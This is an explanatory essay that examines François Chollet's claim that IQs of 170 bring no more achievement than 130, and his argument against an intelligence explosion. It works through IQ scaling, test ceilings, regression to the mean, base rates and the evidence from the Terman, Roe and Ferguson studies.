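# Does a person with an IQ of 170 achieve much more than one with an IQ of 130, and is intelligence the bottleneck?

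## The claim, and the terms it uses

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, wrote that there is no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 are "in any way more likely to achieve a greater impact" in their fields than people who score 130. An IQ is a score on a mental test, scaled so that the average is 100. Chollet made the claim in his essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", also titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that an AI able to improve its own intelligence would not quickly become far more capable than its makers, and he used the most intelligent humans as a test case.

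Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) reprints the passage around that sentence. Chollet first concedes that test scores correlate with socioeconomic success across the whole population, citing Lewis Terman's study of high-scoring children and a later analysis by Strenze that pooled many studies. Someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore much more likely to do well than someone with an IQ of 70. But he writes that the correlation "breaks down after a certain point". Psychologists call this kind of claim the threshold hypothesis, which holds that above some score, often put at 120, more intelligence no longer brings more achievement. As evidence that the correlation breaks down, Chollet offers the reported scores of two celebrated scientists, both in the 120s. He also estimates that roughly 50,000 living people have IQs of 170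 or higher, and asks how many of them will solve a problem a tenth as significant as the one James Watson solved when he helped discover the structure of DNA.

### What an IQ score is

To build an IQ scale, researchers give a large group several tests, combine each person's results into one number, and work out how many standard deviations that number lies from the group's average. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread; on a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. Researchers then multiply the number of SDs by 15 and add 100. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* describes this calculation for its own IQ-like score. An IQ of 130 is 2 SD above the average and an IQ of 170 is 4.67 SD above it, so the gap between 130 and 170 is larger than the gap between 100 and 130.

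An IQ score gives a person's position in a population, not an amount of intelligence. The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and the scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 170 does not have 31 per cent more intelligence than a person with an IQ of 130.

Charles Spearman found in children's school grades that pupils who did well at one kind of mental task tended to do well at the others. This pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, is why it makes sense to add up scores from different tests. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts that Spearman derived from this shared variation a single quantity, the general factor or *g*, which IQ scores are meant to estimate. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample takes two quite different sets of tests, the two general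 factors correlate highly, so *g* does not depend much on the choice of tests. The same paper adds that *g* tends to have stronger links with life outcomes than anything else researchers extract from the scores, and that the reason the tests correlate is still unknown.

The word "intelligence" covers more than this statistic. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* says that most experts define it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning quickly from experience. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. In the 2017 essay he also writes of "expressed intelligence", meaning roughly what people manage to do with their minds in the situation they are in. If intelligence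 means that, it depends on surroundings by definition, and evidence can test only the part of his claim about achievement.

### The intelligence explosion

Chollet was attacking an idea from 1965, which *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes from the mathematician Irving John Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Later versions add a claim about pace. In the philosopher David Thorstad's version, growth accelerates until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. The futurist Ramez Naam, who is a sceptic, says in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that a fast version would take a year, months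 or even days.

An explosion in this sense could still stop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several ceilings at which growth might level off, some of them far below the limits of intelligence itself. One ceiling is the best performance that a given type of algorithm can reach with the available computing power. Proving that growth must end therefore doesn't show how capable machines would become before it does.

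There are now measurements relevant to the hypothesis. Salvaggio cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in a report that Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty", to AI help in writing code. A doubled pace is much less than Good described, but it is the kind of feedback he had in mind.

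### From high scorers to machines

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes Chollet's essay almost point by point, and in it Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes most of the argument. Chollet argues that a brain, a body and an environment produce intelligence together. Tuning the brain alone, he writes, is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which does not raise the output of the line. If the brain determined how well we solve problems, then people with extremely high IQs would live far outside the ordinary and solve problems that others had thought unsolvable. He says that in practice they do not, and he concludes, "Currently, our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence."

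Chollet uses "environment" broadly. In a longer passage quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says it determines how intelligent a person can become, how well they can use that intelligence, and which problems they can solve at all. He later said in an interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time. Chollet said Einstein would otherwise have stayed a patent clerk, and that many people alive today are probably as gifted but have never had such an opportunity.

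Chollet then argues that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, "would likely not develop greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human". His reason is again that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptional IQs would already show exceptional attainment. Finally, he expects self-improving systems to progress in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve, because when one of a system's interdependent parts improves, another becomes the limit.

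He makes a stronger and a weaker version of the claim about high scorers, and the two are easy to confuse. In the sentence on 170 and 130, he denies that there is evidence of any difference at all. Elsewhere he denies only that exceptional intelligence by itself gives a person "proportionally exceptional power" over their circumstances. Good evidence of a modest advantage would refute the first version but not the second. The second is also hard to test, because the IQ scale has no zero, so nobody can say how much achievement would be proportional to a score of 170.

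Chollet also gives other arguments against an intelligence explosion. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He observes that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, and he holds that science has progressed at a roughly linear rate. These arguments don't depend on what people with an IQ of 170 achieve, so they could hold even if the argument from high scorers fails.

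### What "more impact" can mean

A person's impact is what their work changes in their field, and researchers can measure it only through proxies such as papers, citations, patents, prizes or posts held. Even with an agreed proxy, they can compare the impact of higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups in three ways: by the typical member of each group, by the chance that any given member reaches the very top, or by the number of top achievers each group supplies. These comparisons can give very different answers, as some invented figures show.

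| | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Papers by the typical member | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that a member makes a major discovery | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Major discoverers to be expected | 100 | 5 |

The typical higher scorer achieves no more than the typical lower scorer, but a higher scorer is fifty times as likely to make a major discovery. The lower-scoring group still supplies twenty of every twenty-one discoverers because it is a thousand times larger. Averages can also mislead. If one major discovery is worth many thousands of ordinary papers, the higher-scoring group will have a much larger average impact even though its typical member does nothing unusual.

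Chollet moves between these questions without saying so. The phrase "more likely to achieve" is about chances. He is counting top achievers when he says that many of the most impactful scientists had IQs in the 120s or 130s. His remark that legions of mediocre scientists score in the same range is about its typical members. He returns to chances when he discusses the 50,000 people who score 170 or more, but there the standard is a discovery on the scale of DNA, which almost nobody in any group will meet.

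### What "bottleneck" can mean

People use "bottleneck" to mean either whatever explains why some people do better than others or whatever would raise achievement if there were more of it. These can be entirely different things.

Suppose three plots of tomatoes each get two litres of water a day, and the harvest in kilograms equals the quality of the soil times the daily litres of water. Soils of quality 1, 2 and 3 then yield 2, 4 and 6 kilograms. The differences between the harvests come entirely from the soil, because every plot gets the same amount of water. Doubling the water would still double every harvest, to 4, 8 and 12 kilograms.

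Conversely, ability can determine who succeeds without limiting how many people succeed. If a university gives its ten professorships to the ten ablest applicants, ability fully explains who becomes a professor, but there would still be only ten professors if every applicant were abler.

One question is how much of the difference in people's achievements goes with the difference in their IQ scores. Another is how much more people achieve when intelligence rises and everything else stays the same, which is the marginal return to intelligence. "More intelligence" could mean an abler mind, more minds, or faster minds.

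Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, gives the two questions opposite answers. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone is not usually what gave influential individuals their influence, and cites the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he also thinks that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. Crivello also answers the two questions differently. He attributes 99 per cent of a person's control over their surroundings to the century of their birth and less than 1 per cent to IQ (the figures are rhetorical). At the frontier of knowledge, however, he thinks brains are the scarce resource, and he cites the seven-figure pay that AI companies offer for talent.

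Chollet's evidence compares people, so it bears on the explanatory question, but his conclusion about machines is a claim about marginal returns. More recent arguments for his side address marginal returns directly. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which gains little once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell, who disagrees, takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to that bound. This differs from Chollet's 2017 reason for expecting little from a better brain, which was that circumstances keep able people from using the intelligence they have. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) still places the bottleneck outside the mind, but narrows it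 from "environment" to the need to check ideas by experiment, and derives a limit on how much intelligence alone could speed up progress.

### Findings and inferences

Data could in principle settle two of Chollet's claims about people: that the link between scores and success disappears somewhere above the average, and that people with the very highest scores do not solve outstanding problems. His claim that self-improving systems progress linearly or along an S-curve is also empirical. The rest of his argument requires people with IQs of 170 and 130 to achieve equally, but he writes only that "there is no evidence" of a difference. That would be true if researchers had compared many such people and found them equal, but also if nobody had ever assembled enough people with an IQ of 170 to make the comparison.

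Chollet reasons by elimination that circumstances must hold high scorers back, because their scores do not. This follows only if nothing else could hold them back. Persistence, curiosity and a taste for hard problems are traits of the person that an IQ test does not measure, and they could still limit achievement even if scores above 130 made no difference.

Extending the argument from people to machines assumes that the pattern within the range of human scores continues beyond it, and that a machine would run short of the same things as a gifted person, such as training, time and the right problem. It also places people and machines on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence and rejects it because an excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assumptions about a machine's abilities outside the test. Even if the environment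 is the bottleneck today, "no explosion" follows only if more capable machines could not ease that bottleneck themselves.

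## What a score of 170 can and cannot measure

Chollet's figure of 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or higher is about four times too large on the scale most modern tests use, which has a standard deviation (SD) of 15. A score's rarity is the share of a bell curve that lies beyond it. A score of 130 is 2 SD above average, and 2.28 per cent of the curve lies beyond that point, or 1 person in 44. A score of 170 is 4.67 SD above average, and the share is 0.000153 per cent, or about 1 person in 650,000. The world had 7.55 billion people in 2017, so about 12,000 of them would have had IQs of 170 or higher.

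Older editions of the Stanford-Binet IQ test used an SD of 16, which puts a score of 170 only 70 ÷ 16 = 4.375 SD above average. About 1 person in 165,000 scores that high, or some 46,000 people worldwide, so Chollet's number probably comes from a table for the older scale. A 170 on that scale corresponds to about 166 on the modern one.

| Score or higher | Rarity, SD 15 | People, 2017 | Rarity, SD 16 | People, 2017 |
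|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 172 million | 1 in 33 | 230 million |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 10 million | 1 in 410 | 19 million |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 240,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 670,000 |
| 170 | 1 in 650,000 | 12,000 | 1 in 165,000 | 46,000 |

The slip barely affects Chollet's argument, since he would presumably ask the same question about 12,000 people. The rarity of such scores is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check his claim. For every person at or above 170, there are about 15,000 at or above 130. Of the roughly four million children born in the United States each year, about six would reach 170 on these figures. A researcher who wanted to follow a hundred of them would have to find every one born in the country over about sixteen years.

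All these counts are based on the assumptions that scores follow a bell curve far into the tail and that one curve with an average of 100 fits the whole world. Nobody has tested enough people to know whether either assumption holds at 4.67 SD above the average.

### Where the tests stop

A modern IQ is a deviation score, which places a person relative to others of the same age. The publisher gives the test to a norming sample, a group chosen to resemble the population, and uses the results to determine which performance earns which IQ. The most widely used adult test is Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale*. For the current fifth edition, Pearson collected norms in 2023 and 2024 from a sample matched to the census on five demographic variables.

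A representative sample of 2,000 adults should include about 45 with IQs of 130 or more, but the chance that it includes anyone at 170 or more is only about 1 in 330. The test's publisher would have to test 6.5 million people to expect ten who score that high. The publisher can therefore base a score of 130 on a comparison with real people, but has to extrapolate to give a score of 170.

A test can also run out of hard enough questions. In many subtests the questions get steadily harder, and the examiner stops after a run of failures. Pearson notes that gifted people often reach this stopping point late "or not at all". If someone never reaches it, the subtest can't measure how much harder the questions could have become before that person failed. The highest score a test can give, called its ceiling, varies between tests. Sixteen-year-olds can take either the children's test or the adult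 one, and Pearson recommends the adult test for able 16-year-olds because its ceiling is higher.

On the Wechsler tests the overall score normally stops at 160, so a person who might have reached 170 on a harder test gets 160 or less. The limit exists because each subtest is scored from 1 to 19, with an average of 10 and an SD of 3, so nobody can score more than 3 SD above average on any of them. The overall IQ in the current adult edition combines seven subtests. If each pair of subtests correlates at 0.5, the average of the seven scores has an SD of √((1 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 7), or 0.76 of the SD of a single subtest. Someone with full marks on all seven is then about 4 SD above average overall (3 ÷ 0.76), which is an IQ of about 160.

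A test with a low maximum score can make it look as though ability stops mattering above that score. If a test stops at 145, people who would have scored 150, 160 and 170 on a harder one all get 145. Even if those at 170 went on to achieve far more than those at 150, the data would show only that people who scored 145 vary a great deal in what they achieve. In 2005, 79 scientists and academic administrators signed a letter in *Science* saying they saw "little evidence" that people with the very highest scores on standardised tests have more successful scientific careers, which is close to what Chollet wrote twelve years later. Benbow and Lubinski, two psychologists who study mathematically gifted children, reply in *Extending Sandra Scarr's Ideas About Development to the Longitudinal Study* that the usual tests cannot separate the able from the exceptionally able. On the quantitative part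 of the exam for American graduate schools, 30 per cent of candidates in the early 2000s scored 700 or more out of 800.

### Older scores mean something else

Many of the very high IQs people cite come from a different formula. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed as well as an average thirteen-year-old had an IQ of 130, and one who performed as well as an average seventeen-year-old had an IQ of 170. The formula breaks down for adults because performance on these tests does not keep rising with age. A forty-year-old who performed like an average 68-year-old would have an IQ of 170, even though the average 68-year-old does no better on these tests than the average forty-year-old.

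Very high scores were also much more common with ratio IQs. Psychologists who used them published more than a dozen cases of children above 180. On the modern scale, only about 1 person in 20 million reaches 180, which would have been six people of any age in the United States in 1930. A ratio IQ of 170 therefore doesn't place a child among the top 1 in 650,000, and the scores in a list that mixes the two kinds aren't comparable.

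The same confusion appears in the research literature. Benbow and Lubinski write that the top 1 per cent of people covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, from an IQ of about 137 to over 200. The top 1 per cent does start at about 137 if the SD is 16. But on that scale only 1 person in about 5 billion would have a deviation score of 200 or more, and with an SD of 15 only 1 in about 76 billion would, so the upper end can only be a ratio score or an extrapolation. Benbow and Lubinski are right that people in the top 1 per cent differ from one another, but the figure of a third depends on how one constructs the scale.

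### What happens on a second test

People who score extremely high on one test usually score somewhat lower on the next, even if their ability hasn't changed. This is called regression to the mean. About twenty times as many people have a true level of 160 or above as have one of 170 or above, so a score of 170 comes more often from someone below that level who had a good day than from someone above it who had a bad day.

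If two tests correlate at *r*, the best guess for the second score is 100 + *r* × (first score − 100). With a correlation of 0.9, which is high even for good tests, someone who scored 170 on the first test should expect about 163 on the second and has about a one-in-seven chance of reaching 170 again. Someone who scored 130 should expect 127. The expected gap shrinks from 40 points to 36, or to 28 if the correlation is 0.7. So a study that selects both groups from a single test is comparing people whose average abilities differ by less than 40 points, and it will tend to understate whatever difference ability makes.

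Scores from childhood can change much more. The geneticist Elof Carlson, in *Ideas that failed*, recalls scoring 116, 130, 149 and 160 on four IQ tests between the first years of school and his first week at university. This is one man's recollection, the tests may have differed, and people whose scores barely changed are less likely to write about them. Still, someone who saw only his first score would have ranked him in the top seventh of children, well below where his last score placed him.

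### What goes into a high total

People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at the others, but this tendency, called the positive manifold, is weaker among high scorers. Spearman noticed this in the 1920s, and Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found the same pattern in 1989 in the norming samples of the Wechsler tests. The average correlation between subtests was about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 and about 0.4 among those above 122.

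Test ceilings may account for part of this decline, because when many able people get full marks on a subtest, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The top group in the 1989 study consisted mostly of people with IQs in the 120s and 130s, so we can only guess how far the decline continues towards 170.

If it does continue, two people with an IQ of 170 may have earned it with quite different strengths, one in vocabulary and the other in spatial puzzles. The total score would then be a poorer guide to the ability that a mathematician or a novelist needs. A weak link between very high IQs and achievement in one field could then mean only that the total includes abilities the field doesn't use.

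### Giving a hard test to children

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Julian Stanley found a way to get around the ceiling on test scores. According to Nature (2016), his interest in scientific talent grew out of Lewis Terman's study of high-IQ children, which had turned away a future Nobel laureate. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, the college entrance test that Americans normally take at about 17, a method psychologists call above-level testing. By 17, nearly all gifted students score close to the maximum of 800 on each part, as Benbow and Lubinski describe, but at 12 or 13 their scores vary widely.

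The differences in scores correspond to differences in how fast children learn. In summer programmes for talented youth, twelve-year-olds who scored 500 on the mathematical or the verbal part of the test could learn a full high-school course in three weeks, and those who scored 700 or more could learn at least twice as much in that time. Stanley's project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, later tracked more than 5,000 people, and their careers are the best available evidence on differences within the top 1 per cent.

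The SAT doesn't yield an IQ. It measures mathematical and verbal reasoning, and leaves out much of what an IQ test covers, such as spatial puzzles and mental speed. Most 12-year-olds have not yet studied much of its mathematics, so a high score at that age probably depends more on reasoning than it would at 17, though a child whose parents taught her algebra has an advantage.

Researchers can add a child's mathematical and verbal scores to get a general level. They can also subtract the verbal score from the mathematical one to get what Benbow and Lubinski call tilt, which shows whether the child is stronger with numbers or with words. In their sample of 2,409 people, level and tilt were almost uncorrelated (0.02), so each adds information the other lacks.

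In this literature, "the top 1 per cent" can refer to general ability or to one specific ability, such as mathematical, spatial or verbal reasoning, and *From Terman to Today* (Lubinski, 2016) reviews studies of both kinds. A child in the top 1 per cent for mathematics need not have an overall IQ of 135. Above-level tests also still have a ceiling. Two of the 2,409 children scored the maximum of 800 in mathematics by the age of 13, and nobody knows how much higher they could have scored. Above-level scores can rank children within the top 1 per cent, as a test of the threshold hypothesis requires, but they can't identify a group with IQs of 170.

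### The scores of Feynman and Watson

Chollet cites the scores of two celebrated scientists, James Watson and the physicist Richard Feynman. In *Low IQs of Scientists*, a physics forum discussion, Simfish lists Watson at 124 and Feynman at 126, and gives "bio" as the source for both. Nautilus has repeated the claim that both men scored too low to join Mensa, the society for people who score in the top 2 per cent.

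The figure for Feynman's IQ traces back to *Genius*, Gleick's 1992 biography, which says that "his score on the school IQ test was a merely respectable 125". Gleick puts this next to a story about Feynman's first algebra class in high school, but gives no date and doesn't name the test. Warne, in *What Was Richard Feynman's IQ*, says that the original record has never been found. Warne, a psychologist who works for a company with its own online IQ test, thinks Feynman was about 15 and took a short group test with a low ceiling. In an interview reproduced in *Richard Feynman's intelligence* (Khan, 2011), the physicist Steve Hsu suspects that the test measured mostly verbal ability. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses, because nobody has identified the test.

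Feynman's early achievements are better evidence of his mathematical ability. He had mastered calculus by about 15, according to Gleick, and in his last year at school he won New York's annual mathematics championship. In 1939 he came first in the Putnam competition for American undergraduates, by a wide margin. In some years more than half the entrants fail to solve a single problem.

Watson's own account of his IQ is vaguer than the figure in circulation. In *Childhood and school*, part of an interview recorded in 2008 and 2009, he says he thinks he took two intelligence tests. His teachers never told him the results, so he looked at them on the desk. They were "about 120", which disappointed him because he had heard that success probably took 150. He also remembers being the best in his school at reading speed and comprehension. In *My son Rufus, memory and IQ*, he adds that he was poor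 at rotating shapes in his mind and seeing symmetry, and that Francis Crick made up for this by supplying the feeling for symmetry when they worked on DNA. A single total score hides this kind of uneven profile.

A childhood IQ score is only a rough guide to adult IQ. If a school test correlates at 0.7 with a good test in adulthood, children who score 125 will average about 118 as adults, and 95 per cent of them will score between 96 and 139. Feynman's score of 125 was also probably too low. People quote it because of what he did afterwards, and among all the children who score 125, those who later win the Putnam competition are likely to be the ones whose scores were too low.

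Still, some of the modest scores that belong to great scientists may be accurate. Watson didn't think his was a mistake, and said he wouldn't do very well on an IQ test as an adult either. The two cases are decent evidence that a great scientist doesn't need a spectacular score at school. But they can't show whether people at 170 achieve more than people at 130, because neither score comes from a test known to measure as high as 170.

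## Why counting eminent scientists misleads

Chollet supports his claim about high scorers by pointing out that many of the most impactful scientists had IQs in the 120s or 130s. That could be true even if a person at 170 were far more likely than a person at 130 to make a great discovery, because people at 170 are so rare. On the normal curve, about 7,250 people score near 130 for each one who scores near 170. (The earlier ratio of 15,000 to 1 counted everybody above each score, whereas this one compares the height of the curve at the two points.)

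Bayes' rule connects the chance that a person with a given score becomes a great discoverer to the share of great discoverers who have that score:

discoverers at 170 ÷ discoverers at 130 = (chance at 170 ÷ chance at 130) × (people at 170 ÷ people at 130)

Suppose a country has 7,250,000 people with IQs near 130 and 1,000 with IQs near 170. If one in 100,000 people near 130 makes a great discovery, and one in 1,000 near 170 does, a person near 170 is 100 times as likely to make one. Yet the first group produces 72 or 73 discoverers and the second produces one. A historian who looked up the discoverers' scores would find almost nobody near 170 and might conclude that the extra 40 points were useless. The two groups would produce equal numbers only if a person near 170 were 7,250 times as likely to make a great discovery as a person near 130.

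In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum thread about Chollet's essay, one commenter objects that Chollet ignored base rates. Another replies that millions of people have IQs above 150 and asks how many of them have won a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal. Few have, because few prizes are awarded. If IQ is normally distributed, about 3.2 million people had IQs above 150 in 2017, and at most nine people a year win the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine. Even if every winner for forty years had come from that group, only about 1 in 9,000 of its members would have a prize. To learn whether the extra IQ points help, one has to compare the share of prizewinners in that group with the share among people with IQs of 130.

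### Terman's children

Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist whose study Chollet cites, and his group traced 300 eminent people back to their childhoods and followed more than 1,300 gifted children into adulthood (Terman, 1947). Starting in 1921, he searched California's schools for children with IQs of 140 or more, and those he chose averaged about 150, according to Time's *Terman's Kids*. The study of gifted children eventually had 1,528 subjects.

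Many of the children Terman selected became professors, doctors, lawyers or scientists, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys he rejected did. Nature reports that William Shockley, who shared the prize for the transistor, was rejected with an IQ of 129. According to Nautilus, Luis Alvarez was about ten when he scored too low. He won the 1968 physics prize after his work on hydrogen bubble chambers, a tool for studying elementary particles. People often cite the two rejections as proof that IQ tests cannot recognise great scientists.

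Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) tested that conclusion in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists* by simulating Terman's search through 168,000 candidates. Their model allowed for errors in the childhood scores and for a link between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. They found that Terman was unlikely to pick a future laureate, mostly because laureates are rare and his cutoff was high. No practical change to his method would have fixed this.

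A rough calculation gives the same result. Terman's 1,528 subjects were 0.9 per cent of the candidates. Suppose each was 30 times as likely as the average candidate to win a Nobel Prize. The group would then contain 27 per cent of future laureates, and if there were two among the candidates, Terman would miss both 53 per cent of the time. His failure to find Shockley and Alvarez is therefore compatible with either a strong or a weak link between IQ and Nobel Prizes.

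Terman's study also has problems as evidence about IQs of 170. *Does High IQ Equal Success?*, a popular account, counts 80 children in the study who scored above 170, but these were ratio IQs. If the 168,000 candidates were typical children, most likely none of them would score above 170 on the modern scale. The top 80 would be the top 1 in 2,100, which corresponds to scoring above about 150 today.

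Terman also helped his subjects. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* describes the case of Edward Dmytryk, a 14-year-old whose violent father wanted him back. While the authorities deliberated, Terman wrote to them that the boy deserved a break because he was gifted. Nobody can separate the effect of a high IQ from the effect of help from a famous professor.

A comparison within Terman's group is more informative than its lack of prizes. Genetic Literacy Project's *Do super high IQ children end up successful?* (2018) reprints a passage that compares the men who had successful careers with those who did not. Many of the unsuccessful men never finished college, yet the two groups had about the same IQs. This is evidence that something other than IQ separated them. But Terman had excluded almost everyone below the top 1 per cent, so the men's scores covered a narrow range.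 The comparison also concerned ordinary career success rather than great discoveries.

In 1984 the psychologist David Feldman compared all 26 people in Terman's gifted sample who had scored 180 or more with 26 others drawn at random from the rest of the sample. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists 74 per cent of the men in the higher-scoring group as satisfied, against 68 per cent of the other men. Among women the figures were 57 and 64 per cent, but the 57 per cent figure covers only those who had worked.

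Feldman's groups were too small to reveal much about rare achievements. If four people above 180 became eminent and only one of the others did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The groups were also closer in ability than in score. Based on how rare their scores were among the candidates, the 26 top scorers would average about 158 on the modern scale and the others about 141. So even the lower group was far above 130, and probably nobody in either group would have scored 170 today.

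### Starting from the eminent

Catharine Cox, Terman's graduate student, avoided the shortage of geniuses by starting with people who were already famous. For a 1926 volume, she and her colleagues read biographies of some 300 historical figures and estimated their IQs from what they had done when young. Simonton (2020) argues that her work gave Terman's programme plenty of eminent people to study, which it would otherwise have lacked while his own subjects were still at school.

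Cox estimated IQs from biographies, since none of her subjects had taken a test. If a biographer wrote that a boy of five read as well as an average boy of ten, the boy's ratio IQ came out at 200. But biographers look harder for early signs of brilliance in people who later became famous, and they record more about some childhoods than others. Cox's estimates therefore depend partly on the eminence they are supposed to explain. Her sample also leaves out equally precocious children who did nothing remarkable as adults, so it cannot show how likely such a child was to become eminent.

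The psychologist Anne Roe could at least test her subjects. Roe (1952), in *A Psychologist Examines 64 Eminent Scientists*, reports on American researchers whom other scientists had judged outstanding. The Educational Testing Service, which makes college entrance exams, built a hard test for her with verbal, spatial and mathematical parts. Roe (1951) explains that the verbal part used antonyms, while the spatial part asked people to recognise drawings of the same object from different angles. Ferguson (2015), in *The Inappropriately Excluded*, reproduces her results as IQ equivalents:

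| Part of the test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical | 128 | 154 | 194 |

These figures are much higher than the ones people quote for Feynman and Watson. Terman had rejected Alvarez at about age ten, but *Roe's scientists* (2016) reports that he was among the 64, whose median verbal score was 166. The physicists generally did not take the mathematical part, but those who tried it solved nearly everything.

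The conversion to IQ is the weakest part of Roe's evidence. Her test was new, and Ferguson himself mentions "methodological problems". He treats the scores as ratio IQs averaging 152, which he converts to 144 on the modern scale.

Suppose he is right and about half of the 64 scored above 144. About 12.6 times as many people score between 130 and 144 as score above 144. If the whole lower half of Roe's group came from the 130 to 144 band, the two bands produced equal numbers of eminent scientists, so a person above 144 was about 12.6 times as likely to become one. If some of the lower half scored under 130, the advantage was larger still. But if the conversion is ten points too high and half the group scored above only 134, the same calculation gives a minimum ratio of about 1, which would mean no advantage. Roe's data are some evidence that higher scores remain useful well above 130, but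 they are too uncertain to give a firm estimate of the advantage.

### Does the chance of an elite career fall above 133?

Ferguson uses similar data to argue that very high scores go with worse careers. He writes that the chance of entering and remaining in an elite profession, such as medicine, law or science, rises with IQ until about 133, but is a third lower at 140 and 97 per cent lower at 150. He blames unsuitable schools and workplaces for the fall, so he agrees with Chollet that the environment holds able people back. *Choosing Exclusion* (2023) notes that Ferguson's article is often cited, "mainly" by members of high-IQ circles who think they are too clever to succeed.

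Ferguson's evidence consists largely of two samples. He describes the first as 148 members of the Cambridge University faculty with a mean IQ of 126, an SD of 6.3 and a top score of 139. Gibson (1970), in *Biological Aspects of a High Socio-Economic Group*, gives a fuller account of the Cambridge research. The subjects were men under 35 in science departments, and their scores on the Wechsler adult test ranged from 110 to 141, with a mean of 126.5 and the same SD. Gibson interviewed 157 of them. Rawles, in a set of letters by Rawles, Richards and Stephens to *Times Higher Education*, puts the sample in an earlier paper by Gibson and Phyllis Light at 131, not 148. Ferguson's second sample is 80 medical students with a mean of 125 and an SD of about 6.7. One scored 149, and nobody else scored above 138.

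The averages are roughly right, but they describe young scientists at one university and students who had not yet become doctors. Neither group includes judges or company directors. Ferguson concedes that the sociologist Robert Hauser found lower means and wider spreads in such professions, which would make the supposed fall smaller.

The larger error is in the method. Ferguson assumes that scores within the elite professions follow a normal curve with a mean of 126 and an SD of 6.7, and divides that curve by the curve for the whole population. The result is supposed to be the relative chance that a person with each score joins the elite. But whenever the first curve is narrower than the second, it thins out faster at the top, so the ratio must eventually fall. The peak always lies at:

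100 + (elite mean − 100) × 15² ÷ (15² − elite SD²)

With a mean of 126 and an SD of 6.5, the peak is at 100 + 26 × 225 ÷ 182.75, or 132. The formula uses only the mean and SD, which mostly reflect the many people with scores in the 120s. It would give about the same peak even if people at 150 were the most successful of all, as long as there were too few of them to change the mean and SD much.

A commenter in *Article on IQ the Inappropriately Excluded*, a forum discussion, shows this with a hypothetical case in which elite professions reject everyone with an IQ below 120 and choose at random from everyone above it. Someone at 150 therefore has the same chance of entry as someone at 125. The elite then has a mean IQ of 127 and an SD of 6.1, close to the real samples. Applying Ferguson's method to these figures gives a chance of entry that peaks at 132 and falls 97 per cent by 150, even though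 the professions exclude nobody for having a high IQ.

Ferguson answered one critic that his result is "no more amenable to refutation than the assertion that 12×15=180", and that a critic should instead doubt whether elite scores follow a normal curve. His division is correct, but the argument fails because it relies on that assumption. A profession that screens out low scorers cuts off the lower part of the population's curve, and the remaining scores need not follow a normal curve.

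The imaginary world doesn't explain one feature of the Cambridge scores. Under its simple cutoff, four or five scientists in a sample of that size should have scored above 141, but none did, and chance would produce that result only about one time in a hundred. Perhaps the test had too few hard questions to separate the top scorers, or perhaps Cambridge really did hire fewer people in the 140s. People in that range may also have chosen other work more often. *Choosing Exclusion* questions whether the professions on Ferguson's list are the smart choice for someone with many options. But these data cannot show a collapse at 150, because even with no exclusion a sample that small should contain fewer than one person above that score. Researchers can look for such a fall directly in studies that tested able children first and then followed them into their careers.

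### Minimum levels

Counts of successful people are more informative at the lower end of the IQ scale, where there are many more people. About three quarters of people score below 110. If IQ had nothing to do with becoming a Cambridge scientist, roughly 117 of the 157 men Gibson interviewed should have scored below 110, but none did. This is strong evidence of a minimum level. The lack of scores above 150 is evidence of almost nothing, because so few people score that high.

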